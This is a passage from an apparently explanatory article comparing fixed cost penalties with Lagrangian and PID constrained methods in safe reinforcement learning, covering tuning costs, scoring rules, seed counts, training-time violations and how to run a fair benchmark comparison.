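In a small grid world, the final policy explored about equally well with penalty weights spanning several orders of magnitude, as long as the weight was large enough to enforce the constraint. Too large a weight mainly slowed training, which took about 3,500 rounds to converge with a weight of 0.1 and 10,000 with a weight of 100. On a task in which the agent swings up a pole on a cart, weights from 10 to 200 gave similar results.

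Wolf and colleagues also tuned a competing method that adjusts its weight during training, much as a Lagrangian method does. Its policy still oscillated around the limit. Over the last 1,000 rounds in the grid world, that policy was within 0.01 of meeting the constraint 51% of the time, compared with 92% for the constant weight.

Wolf and colleagues' penalty, like P3O's, applies only when the agent exceeds the limit, so in theory a large weight does not make the agent needlessly cautious. The designer has to specify the limit, as with a constrained algorithm, but can keep the weight constant. In practice, results with such a penalty can still be sensitive to its weight. In CRAX, P3O's return on Reacher Reach ranged from 31 to 77 across three starting penalties, though the middle penalty gave the lowest return, which again suggests noise.

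### What happens when the limit changes?

An ordinary fixed penalty usually needs a new weight when the limit changes. In the parcel-robot example, lowering the limit from 25 to 15 rules out the moderate policy, and only weights that were too large for the old limit select a feasible policy. Spoor and colleagues found the same effect on benchmark tasks. In one task, the right weight tripled when they tightened the limit.

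With a constrained algorithm, the designer changes only the limit. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian at limits of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to each one across the CRAX tasks. Tightening the limit by 10 lowered the return much more than loosening it by 10 raised it.

A limit of zero may be an exception. PPO-Lagrangian often collapsed at that limit with SafePO's default settings, so a designer who lowers the limit from a small value to zero may have to retune a Lagrangian method as well.

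One compensating advantage of fixed penalties is that a sweep over weights, such as Spoor and colleagues' 25 or the four in HASARD, shows the return available at many different costs. The designer can use the same runs to choose a weight for any limit in that range, or to decide what the limit should be.

When no limit is obvious in advance, constrained training still requires trial and error, but to choose the limit instead of the weight. Roy and colleagues point out that the researchers who introduced FOCOPS had to train an unconstrained agent to learn what costs were typical before setting their limits. Roy and colleagues avoid this problem by defining every cost as a share of time, so a limit such as "in lava at most 1% of the time" has a clear meaning before anyone has trained an agent.

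### Counting the training runs

These results allow a rough count of the runs a designer would need. Suppose a fixed-penalty search uses either seven weights per constraint, as in Roy and colleagues' grid, or seven runs of bisection, as in Ramirez and colleagues' search. Suppose also that the designer tunes either a Lagrangian method, by trying three step sizes with three starting weights and using the same values for every constraint, or PID control, by trying three values for each of its three gains.

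| Method | One constraint | Two constraints | Three constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, seven weights each | 7 | 49 | 343 |
| Grid as fine as the bisection | 33 | 1,089 | 35,937 |
| Bisection, one weight inside another | 7 | 49 | 343 |
| Bisection, all weights at once | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Lagrangian, settings already known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lagrangian, tuned | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| PID control, tuned | 27 | 27 | 27 |

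The second row has many more runs than the first because five bisection steps narrow the range to 1/32 of its original width, and a grid needs 33 points to match that. In the third row, the designer fully searches for the second weight at every trial value of the first. In the fourth, the designer looks at all the costs after each run and adjusts all the weights together. Seven runs are enough for this only if each weight affects its own cost and no other. Real constraints interact, so the number would usually be higher, but a careful designer should need far fewer than 343 runs.

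For one constraint on one task, tuning a penalty weight takes no more runs than tuning a Lagrangian method from scratch, and fewer than tuning PID control. The Lagrangian method takes fewer runs only if its settings already work without further tuning. With three constraints, it has a clear advantage over any grid search over penalty weights, although Roy and colleagues' agent needed an extra constraint to do the task at all.

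The comparison also changes when a designer has many tasks. For eight tasks with two limits each, bisection would take up to 112 runs, since every task and limit needs its own weight. A Lagrangian method would take 24 if the designer tuned it once with nine runs and reused the settings for the other 15 cases. CRAX suggests this is realistic for meeting limits, since PPO-Lagrangian met nearly all of them with a single configuration. But it rarely had the highest safe return, so getting a good return as well would probably take more runs for each task. Many of those runs would probably go to tuning settings such as the clip, which PPO with a fixed penalty also has.

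## How much does the ranking depend on how results are scored?

The choice of scoring rule can change the ranking a great deal. On HASARD, with the same trained policies, PPOCost comes first in two of the 18 settings if the method with the highest return within the cost limit wins, but in 11 if the method with the highest return minus cost wins.

### Limits the penalty never aimed for

The benchmark's paper, *HASARD* (2025), uses the first rule. The developers chose each limit by experiment to be hard to meet but leave some margin for error. The constrained algorithms were trained to meet these limits, while PPOCost, with its untuned weight, was not.

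Two policies can be compared without a cost limit by calling one better only if it has both a higher return and a lower cost. By that standard, PPOCost beat PPO-PID in two settings and lost to it in three. In the other 13, one had the higher return and the other the lower cost, so which ranks first depends only on the limit. On level 2 of Volcanic Venture, for example, PPOCost had a return of 21.1 at a cost of 3.9, while PPO-PID had a return of 33.5 at a cost of 50.4. A more informative test would give PPO-PID a limit of 3.9 and compare the returns. The developers varied PPO-Lagrangian's limit on level 1, where stricter limits lowered the return, but that experiment did not include PPOCost.

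PPOCost's training logs record the reward after subtracting the penalty, so *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds the penalty back before comparing PPOCost's return with other methods' returns. Without that correction, PPOCost's return on level 1 of Collateral Damage would be 44.7 instead of 68.7.

### Sixteen settings under five rules

The ranking of a constant weight depends on what counts as meeting the limit, even when the weight is tuned to meet it. Spoor and colleagues compared a tuned constant weight with the gradient update and PID control in 16 settings. The table shows their results scored under five feasibility rules. Under each rule, the winner in a setting is the feasible method with the highest average return.

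| Average cost must be | Fixed weight | Gradient update | PID | No feasible method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at or below the limit | 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| at most 5% over the limit | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| at most 10% over the limit | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| at most 20% over the limit | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| at least one standard deviation below the limit | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

If methods are allowed to exceed the limit by up to 10%, the fixed weight also ranks first on Goal at a limit of 25, and on Hopper and Walker2d at a limit of 400. It had exceeded those limits by 2%, 7% and 3%, respectively. In two other settings, first place moves from one Lagrangian method to the other. The gradient update now ranks first on Button at a limit of 25, and PID ranks first on Push at a limit of 10.

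Small misses are therefore part of the reason the fixed weight looked much worse than its rivals under the strict rule. But its five wins, against six and five for its rivals, do not show that it is as good as they are. With ten seeds, the standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by √10. In its five wins, the fixed weight led the next best feasible method by between 0.5 and 1.5 standard errors of the difference, so any of them could easily be due to chance. On Walker2d at 400, for example, it led PID by 245, with a standard error of 423. The Lagrangian methods have four wins that are much less likely to be due to chance, all at a limit of 25. They led the fixed weight by about 15 standard errors on Walker2d, four on Button, and three on both HalfCheetah and Ant.

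The costs are just as uncertain. On Walker2d with a cost limit of 400, the fixed weight's average cost was 410, with a standard error of about 100. Ten runs are too few to tell whether its true average is below 400, or even below the relaxed limit of 440.

In the last row of the table, a method passes only if its cost is below the limit by a safety margin, so that most individual runs are likely to meet the limit. The fixed weight wins more settings under this rule than the two Lagrangian methods together, mainly because its costs were often far below the limit. It wins on Ant at 25, with a return of −2,602, because no other method passes. The rule is also unfair to the Lagrangian methods, which aimed for the limit itself. A designer who wanted a margin would give them a lower limit in training, but Spoor and colleagues did not test this.

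Their averages and standard deviations also allow a rough estimate of how many individual runs met their limits. If the costs of the runs were normally distributed, about 67% of the fixed-weight runs would have met their limits, compared with 58% for the gradient update and 50% for PID. By average cost, the gradient update did better than the fixed weight, meeting the limit in 12 settings against nine. The estimate is crude because cost cannot be negative and some of the distributions must be lopsided, but it shows that counting feasible runs could reverse that order.

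### Near misses in other benchmarks

The strict rule produces odd rankings elsewhere too. On level 2 of Collateral Damage in HASARD, where the cost limit is 5, P3O had a return of 27.4 and a cost of 5.12. PPO-Sauté ranks first with a return of only 6.4, because it was the only method within the limit. On one of the circle tasks in the results of Ji and colleagues, TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 61.0 and a cost of 26.3. It ranks below CUP, another constrained algorithm, which had a return of 56.8 and a cost of 20.5.

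Scoring with a strict cost limit can favor new methods. *CSPO* ranks its own algorithm first on CarGoal, where the cost limit is 25, with a return of 27.1 at a cost of 24.0. PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 27.7 at a cost of 26.8, so it would rank above CSPO if costs up to 10% over the limit were accepted. The confidence intervals for the two returns overlap, and the interval for PPO-Lagrangian's cost includes the limit.

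On HASARD, allowing results to exceed the limit by 5% or 10% does not help PPOCost, which uses an untuned penalty weight. Its smallest violation was 22% over the limit, so its count of feasible settings stays at 11. PPO-PID's count rises from nine to all 18 with the tolerance.

### Where the limit falls on the frontier

The cost limit can matter more than the tolerance. In the parcel-robot example, a constant weight normally selects one of the three policies, while a Lagrangian method can achieve the best mixture on average. The table shows how much return the constant weight loses at different limits.

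| Cost limit | Best mixture | Best single policy within the limit | Return given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 19 | 7.7 | 3 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 8 | 0 |
| 25 | 8.25 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 59 | 9.95 | 8 | 1.95 |
| 60 | 10.0 | 10 | 0 |

The fixed penalty would look perfect at a cost limit of 20, which is exactly the moderate policy's cost, and very poor at a limit of 19. The slope of the frontier determines how much return is lost when a policy doesn't use its full cost allowance. Each unused unit of cost lowers return by about 0.28 units below 20, but only 0.05 above it.

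Neural networks can learn intermediate behaviours, so real results change less abruptly, but the slope of the frontier between return and cost still matters. On Hopper at a limit of 25, where the frontier is steep, the fixed weight's cost was 18 units lower than the gradient update's and its return was 390 lower. The next stretch is nearly flat, and the gradient update's return was 1,683 at costs of both 25 and 358.

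On a steep stretch, the strict rule therefore rewards methods that land just under the limit. A method that stays well under it loses a lot of return, and one that goes slightly over gains return but is disqualified. A weight chosen from a single reading of a smoothed curve is at a disadvantage there. On a flat stretch, a method can stay well under the limit and lose little return, so the ranking depends more on how well each method learned the task.

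Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at limits from both kinds of stretch.

| Task | Recommended cost limits |
|---|---|
| Circle | 20, 150 |
| Goal | 15, 40 |
| Button | 50, 150 |
| Push | 10, 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant | 5, 400 |

The list doesn't include the usual limit of 25 for any task. Spoor and colleagues' own comparison covers only five of these 17 combinations of task and limit: Push at 10 and the four velocity tasks at 400. Some of the recommendations may also need adjusting, because they come from smoothed frontiers. On Circle, the smoothed frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20. But the retrained fixed-weight policy had a return of 45.2 at a cost of 4.8, close to PID's 46.1 at 23.4. The real frontier probably flattens well before 20, which would put both recommended limits on the flat part.

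A limit can also be so loose that it doesn't test safety. Tomilin and colleagues found that on the easiest level of two CRAX tasks, Walker Pathway and the low-ceiling task, even PPO ended within the limit of 25. Any differences between methods there are in return. Both tasks still count among PPOCost's seven safe results on that level.

### How many seeds are enough?

Tomilin and colleagues also measured how much results depend on the number of training runs. They trained all eight algorithms, including PPOCost, with 20 seeds on the easiest level of every CRAX task, then calculated the 95% confidence interval of the final score from smaller numbers of seeds. The figures below are half the width of that interval as a share of the average, taken across all tasks and both return and cost. The last column gives the corresponding figure for the difference between two methods whose scores are equally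 uncertain.

| Seeds | One method | Difference between two methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% | about 127% |
| 3 | about 40% | about 57% |
| 5 | about 22% | about 31% |

With three seeds, as in Ray and colleagues' original Safety Gym study, one method would typically have to beat another by more than half the average score for the result to be clear. GUARD used two seeds. Using more than five seeds reduced the uncertainty only slightly on most tasks. With ten seeds, the uncertainty in one method's score was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle, but about 30% on Point Push, Walker Pathway and the six-legged robot's task. PPOCost's one win in CRAX came on the hardest level of Walker Pathway, where its return was about twice that of the next best safe algorithm. An uncertainty of 30% probably wouldn't explain a gap that large.

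Using few seeds can also make a result look more certain than it is. On Point Push and Reacher Reach, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

An average over a few seeds can hide very different outcomes. On level 1 of Armament Burden in HASARD, PPOCost's return over three archived runs was 5.47 with a standard deviation of 7.73, and its cost was 3.67 with a standard deviation of 5.17. These numbers are consistent with one run with a return of about 16.4 and a cost of about 11, and two runs where the agent did almost nothing. That first run would have earned nearly twice PPO-PID's average return of 9.0, at less than a quarter of PPO-PID's cost. On level 2, the numbers are consistent with two runs with returns of about 11.4 and one with a return of zero.

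A weight of 1.0 could produce very good policies on this task, but not reliably. On level 1, PPOCost's average is below PPO-PID's, its median run is close to zero, and its best run is well ahead of PPO-PID. The best run would matter most to a designer who can train several agents and keep the best, while how often training fails would matter more to one who can train only once.

*CSPO* summarises its five seeds with the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so a single failed run does not count towards the score. This makes the ranking less sensitive to outliers but can hide a method's unreliability. The tuned fixed weight on Ant at a limit of 25 failed too often for the interquartile mean to drop every failure. If its successful runs earned about 3,000, as the other methods did, its average and standard deviation imply that at least four of its ten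 runs failed.

### Violations during training

A final score also doesn't measure how often the agent was unsafe while learning. This matters little in a simulator, where a crash is harmless, but a great deal for a robot learning in the real world.

In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, PPO-Lagrangian's average final cost was below the limit of 25 on both Ant (22.5) and Walker2d (13.5). But in complete training logs from separate runs, its cost was above the limit at 39% of updates on Ant and 42% on Walker2d.

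Tomilin and colleagues compared four constrained algorithms by their average excess over the limit throughout training. On the easiest level, P3O learned faster than PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID on five of the eight tasks, but it had the largest excess on every task except Point Circle. On the humanoid speed-limit task, P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself, although its final policy met the limit. PPO-PID had a smaller excess than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the limit.

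Neither study reports how many violations occur during training with a fixed penalty. A fixed penalty could do well on this measure because it applies its full weight from the first update. But an agent that never learns the task may also cause few violations, so a designer would need to look at the return as well.

The period over which violations are counted also matters. *CSPO* measures how often a method exceeds the limit only after the first 30% of training, which leaves out the period when a full penalty from the start should help most. It also measures how many rounds of training a method takes to get back under the limit, and how much return it keeps while doing so. Recovery time is a sensible measure for an algorithm that responds to the limit, but a method with a fixed penalty may never get back under the limit if the penalty's weight is too small.

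### Scores that ask a different question

Calian and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the return for each unit of cost above the limit, instead of using a strict cut-off. With a similar penalty of 5 units of return per unit of excess cost, the fixed weight wins all four velocity tasks in Spoor and colleagues' results at a limit of 400, whereas under a strict cut-off it wins only HalfCheetah. On Ant, for example, the penalty lowers its return from 4,023 to 3,492, which is still higher than the gradient update's 2,727.

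The charge is itself a penalty weight that someone has to choose. The fixed weight loses on Hopper if the charge is above about 9, on Ant if it is above about 12, and on Walker2d if it is above about 91. Calian and colleagues set a charge as large as the highest possible return, which comes close to the strict rule. Noise in the returns and costs also affects a penalised score, so these four wins are no more certain than the earlier ones.

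Other measures describe how the cost is spread out. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) reports the average cost of the worst half of episodes alongside the overall average. For CPO on a Safety-Gymnasium goal task, the overall average was 42.6 and the worst-half average was 85.2, so the other half of the episodes must have had no cost.

Their main proposal is a measure of prolonged violations, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. They calculate it in four steps.

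1. For each episode in a batch, they find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. They take the largest of these values in the batch.
3. They divide training into thirds and keep the worst 10% of the batch values in each.
4. They average the values that remain.

Suppose two 50-step episodes each contain eight unsafe steps, consecutive in one episode and all separate in the other. Both episodes have a cost of 8, but the first stage of the EMCC calculation gives 0.16 for the first and 0.02 for the second. A fixed penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward in both cases, and so does a Lagrangian method at any given weight. EMCC therefore measures something that neither method is designed to reduce, unless the cost signal penalizes consecutive unsafe steps more heavily than separate ones.

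Eckel and colleagues trained five constrained algorithms with three seeds and found that ranking them by EMCC could give a very different order from ranking them by cost. The table shows three of the algorithms on a task in which the Point robot drives in a circle, with a cost limit of 25. The cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training.

| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost | Cost rate | EMCC, last third |
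|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 19.8 | 74.7 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| CPO | 35.5 | 13.2 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 57.5 | 182.4 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

SAC-Lagrangian has the best EMCC of the three but by far the highest cost, at more than seven times the limit. On a simpler task that Eckel and colleagues designed, TRPO-Lagrangian had a low EMCC late in training because it had learned a short, direct path through the unsafe region. For this reason, they recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve. EMCC can distinguish brief violations from long ones but cannot replace a cost limit.

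The experiments did not include a fixed penalty, so its EMCC is unknown. A large constant weight might keep violations short, because each extra unsafe step reduces the agent's reward, but a policy that has failed to learn the task might still stay in an unsafe area for a long time.

### What a fair comparison requires

A comparison should give each method the same number of training runs for tuning and use the same rule to pick its best settings. Those runs should also cover the settings that all the methods share, such as PPO's clip parameter. Spoor and colleagues tuned only the constant penalty weight, while the HASARD and CRAX comparisons left it untuned.

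For the fixed penalty, the designer should use these runs to search separately at each limit, adjusting the weight until the cost is close to that limit. For a Lagrangian method, the designer can use the same number of runs to retune its settings.

Each task needs at least two limits, one on a steep part of the frontier and one on a flat part. Both should be tight enough that an agent trained without a penalty would break them. If the limits come from a sweep of constant weights, those runs should not be used to tune the fixed penalty unless the other methods get as many tuning runs.

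After tuning, researchers should run every method again with about ten seeds, and more on tasks where training often fails. They should test each run's final policy on fresh episodes, as Tomilin and colleagues did with 128, and report its return and whether it met the limit. The share of runs that met the limit then shows how often a designer who trains one agent would get a safe one. If the goal is for nine runs in ten to meet the limit, researchers should tune every method for that, using a larger weight for a fixed penalty and a lower limit during training for a Lagrangian method.

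Such a comparison would not need more computing than earlier studies. Suppose three methods are tested on 16 combinations of task and limit, and for each combination every method gets nine candidate settings with three seeds each, followed by ten new runs. That makes 1,776 runs, fewer than the 2,480 in Spoor and colleagues' study. Fast simulators make experiments on this scale practical. Tomilin and colleagues say their full CRAX evaluation takes two weeks on a single graphics processor, and estimate that an equivalent one on Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year.
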